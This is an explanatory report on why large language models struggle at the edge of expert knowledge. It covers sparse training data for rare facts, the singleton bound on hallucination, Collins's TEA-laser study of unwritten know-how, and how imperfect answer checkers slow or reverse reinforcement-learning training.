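# AI at the edge of expert knowledge: scarce training data and the difficulty of checking answers

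## What models learn from, and how their answers are checked

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text a user gives it. It acquires its knowledge in training, mostly from things people have written, and can then produce essays, computer code or mathematical proofs on request. Scientists now also ask these models questions at the edge of expert knowledge, meaning questions whose answers only a few specialists can judge, or that nobody has yet answered.

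This has gone remarkably well in mathematics. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes among the past year's AI results a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

How far AI deserves the same trust in other subjects, such as medicine or a field with forty specialists worldwide, depends on coverage and validation, which are easy to confuse. *Coverage* is how much information about a subject the model's training data contains. Where coverage is thin, the model may not have seen enough to form a good answer. *Validation* is checking whether an answer is good. Where validation is hard, good and bad answers can look much alike.

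### Learning from text

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each step is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is close to zero when the model was nearly sure of the token and large when the model had almost ruled it out, and it doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes pretraining as a kind of imitation, since it pushes the model towards recreating patterns in human writing.

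Companies publish only outlines of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text for that model, which the company released in September 2026. The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and academic, patent and government sites. OpenAI did not design its own web crawler to get past paywalls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists public web pages and both public and private datasets, and excludes pages behind a password.

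Specialist literature behind subscriptions therefore has to reach a model some other way. OpenAI has partnerships that can provide access to private archives, works with experienced professionals who write new material, and uses other models to generate synthetic text in subjects where specialised data is scarce. Synthetic text can give a model more practice with what the generating model already had, but it is a doubtful substitute for a measurement that nobody has published.

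Current AI systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI.

### Learning from scores

After pretraining, developers train the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a score, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn through this training to produce a long chain of thought before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

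*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, describes a widely used training method called group relative policy optimization. Suppose a model answers the same question eight times, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If two are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The method rescales these differences by the spread of the scores, then uses them to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

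The scores can come from people's preferences between answers or from a checker (often called a verifier), which is any procedure, program or person that determines whether an answer is right. When a program computes the score by testing the answer, for instance against a known result, researchers call the score a verifiable reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats preferences and verifiable rewards as complements. A program's scores are often less noisy than human preferences, but right answers may be rare and the scores usually capture a narrow notion of quality. Tasks that are subjective or depend heavily on context still need people.

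Human graders are slow and expensive, though. Toner points out that if a human has to grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to grade, and that more complicated tasks need more specialised graders. This is one reason to expect that how easily a task can be checked will determine how easily a model can be trained on it.

It also means that a model may still learn a subject that its training data barely covers. Reinforcement learning does not require a text that contains the answer. A question and a reliable way to check answers can be enough, provided the model sometimes gets the question right.

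### A sum and a disease

If a model is asked to add one quarter and one quarter, a program can immediately compare its answer with the 1/2 in the answer key, which lists the answers that the test's authors consider correct. But if the model writes 0.5, a program that compares the answers character by character will mark it wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

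Checkers can also pass wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that a checker passes is its false acceptance rate. Some language models that developers use to judge other models' answers have approved a response consisting of a single colon. When the question is a sum, anyone can check the judge's verdict by doing the arithmetic.

The amyloid cascade hypothesis holds that a build-up of a protein fragment, amyloid beta, triggers Alzheimer's disease. *The γ-secretase complex* dates the hypothesis to 1991 and describes it as the most widely accepted explanation of the disease. No program can test whether it is true, and more than three decades of medical research have not settled the question.

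One way to test the amyloid hypothesis is to look for people who have plenty of amyloid but no dementia, and there are many. *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable?* cites the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, in which more than 60% of people over 85 had significant amyloid accumulation while fewer than 10% developed dementia. Defenders of the hypothesis revised it in response but kept its central idea. Some proposed that small toxic clusters of the amyloid fragment do the damage, and others that the process takes a very long time.

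Another test is to remove the amyloid and see whether patients benefit. *Beyond the Cochrane review* (2026) reports that before 2022, every potential treatment aimed at amyloid had failed to show a significant clinical benefit. Lecanemab and donanemab were then each tested in a phase 3 trial, the late stage of testing on which regulators usually base approval. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that both trials found a statistically significant slowing of decline in early disease and substantial clearance of amyloid.

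A referee who had to mark the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease right or wrong would have had decent grounds for "wrong" in 2021 and better grounds for "right" a few years later. Even the successful trials most directly test whether the drugs slow decline, and it takes a further inference to conclude that amyloid starts the disease. A rival mechanism proposed by a model would take just as long to test, and no developer could delay a training run until the result was known.

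### Coverage and validation come apart

Alzheimer's disease has an enormous literature, so a model can have ample training data on it, yet nobody can tell whether the model's answer to the central question is right. In other cases, training data is scarce but answers can be checked. These four examples cover the combinations of ample or scarce data with answers that can or can't be checked.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
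|---|---|---|
| **Much text** | School algebra | Nutrition advice |
| **Little text** | An obscure combinatorial construction | A new theory in a small field |

School algebra fills countless textbooks, and a pupil can check a solution by putting it back into the equation.

Jenne and colleagues gave OpenAI's models a random sample of 200 conjectures that mathematicians had posed in recent preprints. Hardly anyone except the people who posed them can have written about most of these conjectures. Yet some of the counterexamples the models proposed were graphs (points joined by lines) with only five points. A reader can usually check on paper, or with a short program, whether five points joined in a ring break a proposed rule. It was harder to judge whether the people who posed the conjecture had meant to include such small cases.

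Text about nutrition, by contrast, is abundant, but much of it conflicts. To settle whether eating an egg every day shortens life, researchers would ideally assign people to diets at random and keep them on those diets for decades, which nobody is likely to manage. A model can still produce a fluent answer, but how often a claim appears in its training data is poor evidence that anyone has tested it.

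An example for the last box would be a new account of how a little-studied family of extinct languages split apart. The model may have only a dozen papers to learn from. No speakers are left to consult, and the few people who can judge the proposal may include its chief opponents.

Toner distinguishes between whether a question has a definite answer and whether an answer is easy to verify. Whether a certain reaction pathway will yield a certain substance has a definite answer, but someone must run the experiment to learn it. A poem that has to fit a list of formal constraints has no single correct version, but checking the constraints is quick.

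The remedies also differ. A developer can improve coverage by paying specialists to write more about their subject, but the extra text does little to improve validation if those specialists cannot tell a sound new theory from an unsound one.

### Three sorts of question at the edge

How to test a model on questions like these depends on what people already know about the answers.

Some answers exist only in a researcher's unpublished notes. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from ten questions with such answers. Each question came up in an author's own mathematical research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The team kept the answers encrypted until about a week after releasing the questions, because AI systems now search the literature so well that a correct answer to a published problem may show only that the system found the published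 solution. The answer, or a similar one, may also already be in the training data, a problem known as contamination. The team tried out about twenty questions and would keep one only if the AI system found no earlier answer that the team had missed.

A typical mathematician might produce only a few such questions a year, and once published, they can no longer serve as unseen tests. Grading also requires experts, because a correct proof may differ from the one the author had in mind. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) turned the informal experiment into a formal benchmark with four AI systems. Both batches involve proving statements that someone else has formulated. Abouzaid and colleagues state explicitly that their test does not cover choosing the questions or developing new theories.

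Other questions have settled answers that few people know. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a collection of 2,500 of them, from nearly a thousand contributors. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The answer is a number, so a machine can grade it. Keeping the answers secret matters less here than choosing obscure questions, and the organisers required questions that a quick internet search would not answer. They also rejected questions that the models of the day could already answer, so early scores were low by design. The test depends on a correct answer key, but errors in the key are hard to catch when only a few people can judge a question.

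Unanswered questions have no answer key. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 from roughly three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and had language models check each proposed answer for errors. The screening is meant only to rule out false answers before human experts review the rest. Measuring how well it works requires questions with known answers, so Nie and colleagues used *Humanity's Last Exam* and 30 Stack Exchange questions that did have answers. They found that performance carried over from the exam to the 30, but this kind of test cannot establish that it carries over to questions nobody has answered.

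Lean partly solves the problem of checking answers in mathematics. It is a language for writing statements and proofs so that a small program can check every step, even if nobody knows the answer beforehand. The program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi note, and people must still judge whether that statement matches what they meant.

Most sciences have nothing comparable, so the evidence on how far to trust AI at the edge of expert knowledge is mixed. Some of it comes from theory about how training works, studies of what the training text contains, and training experiments. Some comes from tests that expert referees grade, machine-checked proofs, and case reports on results that AI companies have released. Outside mathematics, there are exams that specialists write, laboratory experiments, and surveys of working scientists. Many of these methods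 depend on an answer that somebody already has. Each matters here for what it shows about AI's reliability where the experts themselves are unsure.

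## How much a model learns about subjects few people write about

A field with forty specialists produces little writing, and that writing leaves out much of what they know. Their newest results may be too recent to appear in a model's training data. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, so others can rarely learn from the literature which unsuccessful approaches have already been tried. Companies and hospitals keep much of their data private. Researchers also pass on some know-how in the lab without writing it down.

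Researchers call rarely mentioned knowledge the long tail. On a graph that ranks facts by how often a web-sized collection of text mentions them, a few facts on the left are mentioned far more often than the rest, which form a long, low tail to the right. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts the tail by language, culture, specialist subject and time. The edge of expert knowledge falls mainly under the last two categories. The specialist category includes tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to spell it out, and the time category includes whatever happened after a model's training data ends.

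Training also makes rare facts hard to learn. Each mention of a fact adjusts the model's parameters only slightly, and later updates may overwrite the adjustments from a fact mentioned just three times. The model can also reduce its training error by learning a generalisation instead of the specific fact. For example, guessing that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant would usually be right, but it would be wrong for a minor astronomer.

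Including the relevant evidence in the prompt does not always help. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which openly available models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in the sample, even when the prompt described the patients' relevant signs.

### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, found an unusually clear case of unwritten know-how in the early 1970s. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1970. Several could fit in a room, and a laboratory that had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

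Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was already considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that had a working laser, or hired someone who had worked at such a laboratory.

In a 2021 Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains one reason people failed to build a working laser from a circuit diagram. The diagram showed a lead running from a large capacitor to the upper electrode. Anyone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has more inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, and the laser needed a very fast pulse. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close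 to the electrode.

The builders could always tell whether a laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke, but they had too little written guidance on how to build one.

Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Scientists at competing British laboratories would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more.

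Other gaps existed because the builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the machining impossible. But a British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

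Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins chose experimental physics partly because know-how is easier to see there than in theoretical work. Collins and Thorne (2026) also point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that physicists later came to describe the two ways of mounting the capacitor in terms of inductance, and that this explanation of the missing detail reached the written literature. A current model can therefore learn about the lead from text, including Collins's own, but not about details that laboratories are still passing on by word of mouth.

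### Counting the documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how strongly a model's recall of a fact depends on the amount of relevant text in its training data. For each question in two large sets of factual questions, they counted the relevant training documents using entity linking, in which a program matches the names in a text to entries in a database of people, places and things. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

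Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The resulting counts were rough. When the team read a sample of 300 supposedly relevant documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000.

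Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by looking at how accurately people answered one of the question sets with the background text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models were least accurate.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that originally had only a few, because both models did badly on them.

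Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was slow. Accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM had. Their introduction gives 10<sup>15</sup> as an example of the scale required. The thousandfold gap between the two figures shows how unreliable a straight-line extrapolation is so far beyond the data.

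### What newer models recall

BLOOM is an old model for this field, and current models recall far more. But in models whose training data researchers can inspect, recall still depends on document counts. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) studied nanochat, a family of small models whose training collection of 97 million web documents is public. The versions with about two billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty documents as on questions whose answers appeared in one to five. The smallest versions, with about 560 million parameters, got hardly any questions right, and their accuracy did not rise with the number of documents.

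Outsiders cannot repeat the count for the strongest models because the companies that make them do not publish the training text. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested these models another way in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They began with web pages that a standard quality filter throws out and looked for pages that disagreed about the same fact. They kept 1,094 cases in which authoritative sources supported both versions. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910 and another as August 27. They had 32 models answer questions about these facts without searching the web.

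A model failed a question if it gave neither version or added a wrong answer. The three models that most often gave both versions failed on fewer than 3% of the questions, but they gave both only about half the time. The failure rate depended heavily on model size, falling within the Qwen3.5 family from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion.

The two tests measure different kinds of rarity, so this result is weaker evidence against the forecast of 10<sup>18</sup> parameters than it appears. The largest Qwen3.5 model does have less than a millionth of that number, but Pan and colleagues kept only facts that sources such as Wikipedia also supported, and their subjects included Mother Teresa, who is well known. Their result is good evidence that the best models have absorbed much of the little-read web, but weaker evidence about whether models know a measurement that appears in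 three conference papers.

Incomplete answers may matter more at the edge of expert knowledge. Pan and colleagues counted the pages on each side of a disagreement. When the counts were uneven, answers favoured the more common version, and they were more complete when the rarer version had more pages. If scientific disputes behave the same way, a model asked about a small field may give the account of the school that publishes most and leave out its rival's. A reader from outside the field would have no way of noticing. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering questions about rare subjects, describes earlier work reporting that models also tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones.

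### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on error-free text would still *hallucinate*, or make plausible but false statements, about rare facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Birthdays are the standard example, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's.

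The argument rests on several assumptions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is equally likely to be any of the possible answers and has no connection with the answers to other questions.
- The training text contains no false answers.
- Questions come up in use about as often as they do in training.
- The model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the training text.

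A weather forecaster is calibrated in a similar sense if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because correcting a systematic mismatch between its probabilities and the actual frequencies would be an easy way to reduce the training penalty.

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays. Some famous people's birthdays appear dozens of times, but 2,000 people's birthdays appear only once. These 2,000 statements are the singletons, and the singleton rate is 2,000/10,000, or 20%.

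If we pull out one of the 10,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the others mentions that person's birthday. A new question of the same kind is much like that statement, so about 20% of new questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the model's training data. If the model always names a date, it will get nearly all of those wrong, since a guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. Its error rate will therefore be about 20%, or higher if it also gets wrong some of the birthdays that were in its training data.

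Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed. A model with a perfect memory would get all 2,000 singletons right and still get about a fifth of new questions wrong.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training statements, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The term containing *N* allows for chance variation. For 10,000 statements it is about 0.9, which is much larger than the singleton rate of 0.2, so the 20% in the example is a reasonable estimate but the theorem does not guarantee it. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the theorem guarantees that a calibrated model has an error rate of at least about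 18%.

A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer, because "I don't know" counts as a valid response under the theorem. A program that looked up answers in a fixed table and returned "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. In the birthday example, the training text always gives a date, so a model that often declines no longer matches the text. This makes *δ* large, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that the model will make any errors. Later stages of training can teach a model to decline, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by giving no credit for it.

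Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, at least in a simplified setting, a model that still answers freely cannot avoid errors by giving up calibration. If it assigns some probability to statements outside its training data, it very probably assigns some to false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training text does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

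Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that the training data gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. The second assumption roughly holds for birthdays but is wrong for mathematics, because a mathematician can often prove one unseen statement and refute another.

### New language and the consensus answer

In the September 2026 essay *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, Collins thinks missing facts are the lesser problem. The essay begins with BACON, a computer program that was supposed in the 1980s to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out what counted as data. In Collins's view, scientists settle such matters within a community, which invents new language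 for problems that nobody foresaw. People learn that language by taking part in the community, which a model does not do.

Collins and Thorne illustrate this with a paper that Collins once sent to a few gravitational-wave physicists. In it, a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists thought it was professionally written but chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and they thought the paper was typical of a movement against relativity that physicists had left behind. Collins and Thorne argue that experts acquire such judgement largely through conversation in small groups. They concede that a model might reach the same verdict from publication statistics, but argue that those statistics would also rule out every radical idea at the start.

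*Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes an exchange at a physics conference in March 2026. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, said that "LLMs generate the consensus response to hard questions," whereas physicists are at their best when they give a different answer, "which is what AI is incapable of doing." The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz took the opposite view and predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years.

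*LLMs can't jump* (2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, argues that models can find patterns and verify theorems but cannot invent a new cause to explain a surprising result.

The mathematical results of 2026 count against part of this. A conjecture is a statement its proposer expects to be true, so the AI that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture was not repeating the consensus. Nor could it have copied the disproof from the literature, because the problem was open. Ginsberg's "incapable" is therefore too strong, and so is Collins and Thorne's claim that models seem to get cleverer because people have written more for them to absorb, not because the models reason better.

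Reinforcement learning could help a model find correct answers that differ from the consensus. Pretraining favours common continuations, but a checker's score does not depend on how common an answer is, so training on those scores can favour an unusual argument that works.

Collins's own argument holds up better, because he exempts mathematics. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, where people have already fixed the rules or agreed on the data, and he counts mathematical problems, chess and predicting how proteins fold as examples. The unit distance problem fits his description, since a person had posed it in terms mathematicians already shared.

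The difficulty is deciding which fields are closed. If a field counts as closed only once a computer has succeeded in it, no success could count against him. A fair test would pick the open fields in advance. The early search for gravitational waves would have qualified as open, since physicists then disagreed about whether a working detector should be detecting anything.

Not all of these critics think the limits are permanent. Ginsberg and Schwartz predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model listening in on a community of specialists, as Collins did with gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, but they think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics.

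### Looking things up, and paying experts to write

In *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches along with the question, so the model can use facts it has not memorized. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. Giving models three paragraphs found by ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, but the search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph for rarer facts.

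*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that searches a model's own training data. One component finds documents, another checks that they are relevant, and a third answers the question. The system greatly reduced the difficulty with rare subjects and worked better than searching outside sources. Evidently a model can benefit from being given a document it was already trained on.

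How well the training data covers a subject still matters when a model can retrieve documents. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, giving the largest models a passage containing the answer raised their accuracy on one set of questions from about 25% to about 50%. Even with such a passage, the models did better when the answer had also appeared in their training data. Irrelevant passages lowered accuracy, and adding more of them lowered it further.

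When a model can search, thin coverage of a published fact is a much smaller obstacle. But someone must have written the fact down, and the search must find the document, which may be behind a subscription. In 1971, a perfect search would have found every paper on the TEA laser, but a reader would still have made the mistake of putting the capacitor on the bench, because its correct position hadn't been published.

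The other remedy is to pay specialists to write the missing text, as OpenAI does. This makes most sense for things that specialists know and could easily explain but have had no reason to publish, such as which experiments failed or why nobody in the field trusts a particular data set. However, a small field may have only forty or so specialists to hire.

A model may also need many mentions of a fact to retain it, and adding new facts late in training can increase hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

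Collins's laser study describes a case that comes close to testing how much thorough expert writing can convey. A later article on the TEA laser was unusually detailed, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Even with this much detail, an American university laboratory that set out to build a laser from the article began by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins wrote before the outcome was known.

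Experts also cannot write down what they have not noticed. A member of the original Canadian laboratory realised that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience. A specialist without that experience, however well paid, would probably have left the transformer out of a written account.

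### Recalling a fact and working one out

The document counts and the singleton bound concern recall, which is different from reasoning to a new fact. Kandpal and colleagues studied short factual questions and left open whether other tasks depend on document counts in the same way. The limit is clearer for the singleton argument. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the argument, distinguishes arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch, from facts that can be worked out by rules. A model that has never seen a particular sum can still add the numbers, so the share of sums that appear only once in its training data is a poor guide to how often it will add wrongly.

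Many scientific questions require both knowing a fact and reasoning from it. Suppose a chemist asks whether a little-studied catalyst will survive a hotter reaction. It is easy to compare the reaction's temperature with the temperature at which the catalyst breaks down. But the breakdown temperature may appear in one obscure paper, and a model that has not seen the paper may have no good way to work it out.

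A model could reason correctly from a number it had made up, or, in a harder problem, recall every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Thin coverage in the training data helps explain the made-up number. It explains much less about the faulty reasoning, which may depend more on whether a checker was available to score the model's attempts during training.

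## Why a reliable checker matters in training: the theory

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), makes a general claim about AI training: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
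- **Scale:** a developer can check many solutions at once.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely follows the solution's real quality.
- **Graded scores:** the scores can rank many solutions to the same problem.

One task that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven identical smaller hexagons. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, has worked on problems like this. A program can quickly check whether a proposed arrangement fits and how large the outer hexagon is, but not whether a smaller one is possible. By contrast, testing a new diet, such as "Eat only bison and broccoli," takes years, even though proposing it takes only a moment.

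People can make some tasks easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a program, but nobody can write an answer key for an open question.

Another AI researcher, Andrej Karpathy, made a similar claim in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy focuses on how far an AI can "practice" a task, which requires being able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently and score each one automatically. A drug trial does badly by this standard because researchers cannot return patients to their condition before treatment. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* welcomes Karpathy's focus on checking but warns that checking might be harder than training the models.

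Wei supports the claim by arguing that models learn most when training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information, which requires fast and accurate scores. Wei also observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check, and that models have solved them.

The observation is weak evidence because, as Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. We can therefore learn little from it about how models do on tasks that are hard to check. Wei also says that ease of training is "proportional" to ease of checking, but gives no way to measure either. The prediction that, within a few years, AI will solve every solvable problem that meets the five conditions is hard to refute, since anyone can call an unsolved problem unsolvable. The argument is stronger, and simple arithmetic can make much of it precise.

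### One training step

In the earlier example of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), two of a model's eight attempts are right, so the mean score is 0.25. The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each attempt's *advantage* is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

right attempts: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73

wrong attempts: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58

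Training reinforces an attempt more strongly when its advantage is larger. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more than a common one.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so if a model makes two errors that cancel out and reaches the right number, training reinforces the errors along with the sound steps. Gupta and Joshi point out that passing such an attempt is a false acceptance if the aim is valid reasoning.

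In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how quickly a model improves on a problem under a simplified version of this method. With a perfect checker, the speed is proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]<sup>3/2</sup>, where *p* is the model's current success rate. Learning is fastest when the model gets the problem right half the time, and about 4,000 times slower when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

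### Problems beyond the model's reach

On a very hard problem, nearly every group consists of eight failures, from which the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.8%, so the developer would need about 125 groups, on average, to get one the model could learn from. At a success rate of 50%, only about 0.8% of groups are useless because every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to give problems of medium difficulty more weight in training.

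Making the groups larger helps little when success is very rare. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), a model that had not practised on easier puzzles attempted 1,024 hard Sudoku puzzles presented as images. With eight attempts at each puzzle, 99.7% of the groups were useless because every attempt failed. Raising the number of attempts from four to sixteen reduced the useless share only from 99.9% to 99.4%.

A model that repeatedly fails a problem may still be able to solve it. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, failed 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems on all 64 attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 1% would produce 64 straight failures about half the time. If the true rate is zero, more attempts will not help. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen reasoning the model already uses occasionally but cannot reliably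 create reasoning it never uses. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is usually how many attempts a developer can afford.

Training on easier problems first can raise the success rate on harder ones. After training on two easier sets of puzzles, the Sudoku model had useless groups on 54.7% of the hard puzzles, down from 99.7%. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) defines difficulty by the current model's success rate, so a problem that is too hard early in training may become useful later.

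Partial credit can also give different scores to attempts that all fail. Suppose a program must pass ten tests, and the model's best attempt passes four while the others pass one each. With all-or-nothing scoring, every attempt gets 0. If the score is the share of tests passed, the best attempt gets 0.4 and the model can learn from it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that partial credit let a model start improving on problems it had never fully solved, but that progress soon levelled off. Switching to all-or-nothing scores after this warm-up worked better than using either kind of score throughout.

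A third remedy is to give the model the beginning of a correct solution and have the model complete it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) found that success rates generally rose as the model received more of the solution.

These remedies are harder to apply to an open question. A developer can't show the model the start of a correct solution, because nobody has one. Easier versions of the question may exist, but solving them may not help much with the full question. To give partial credit, someone has to know which incomplete attempts are on the right track, and specialists may disagree about that.

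### When a checker makes random mistakes

So far we have assumed a perfect checker. Suppose instead that it accepts right answers at rate *t* and wrong answers at rate *f* (the false acceptance rate), and that its mistakes do not depend on anything else about the answer.

A right answer then has an expected score of *t*, and a wrong answer has an expected score of *f*. If the model is right with probability *p*, the mean score is *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*. Subtracting that mean gives the expected advantages before the method divides by the standard deviation:

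right answers: *t* − [*f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*] = (*t* − *f*)(1 − *p*)

wrong answers: *f* − [*f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*] = −(*t* − *f*)*p*

With a perfect checker, *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the advantages are 1 − *p* and −*p*. An imperfect checker multiplies both by *t* − *f*. For example, a checker that passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones keeps 85% of the signal. If a checker passes right and wrong answers equally often, the signal disappears. If it passes wrong answers more often than right ones, training makes the model worse.

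Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs. They took verdicts from a set of tests, which they treated as correct, and randomly changed some of them. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt before training. After training, the averages over five runs were:

| Right answers passed (*t*) | Wrong answers passed (*f*) | *t* − *f* | Problems solved |
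|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow the predicted order. In the simplified theory, a checker with any positive *t* − *f* eventually gets the model to the same accuracy as a perfect checker would, but more slowly. The experiment stopped after two passes through the training problems, which was too early to confirm this.

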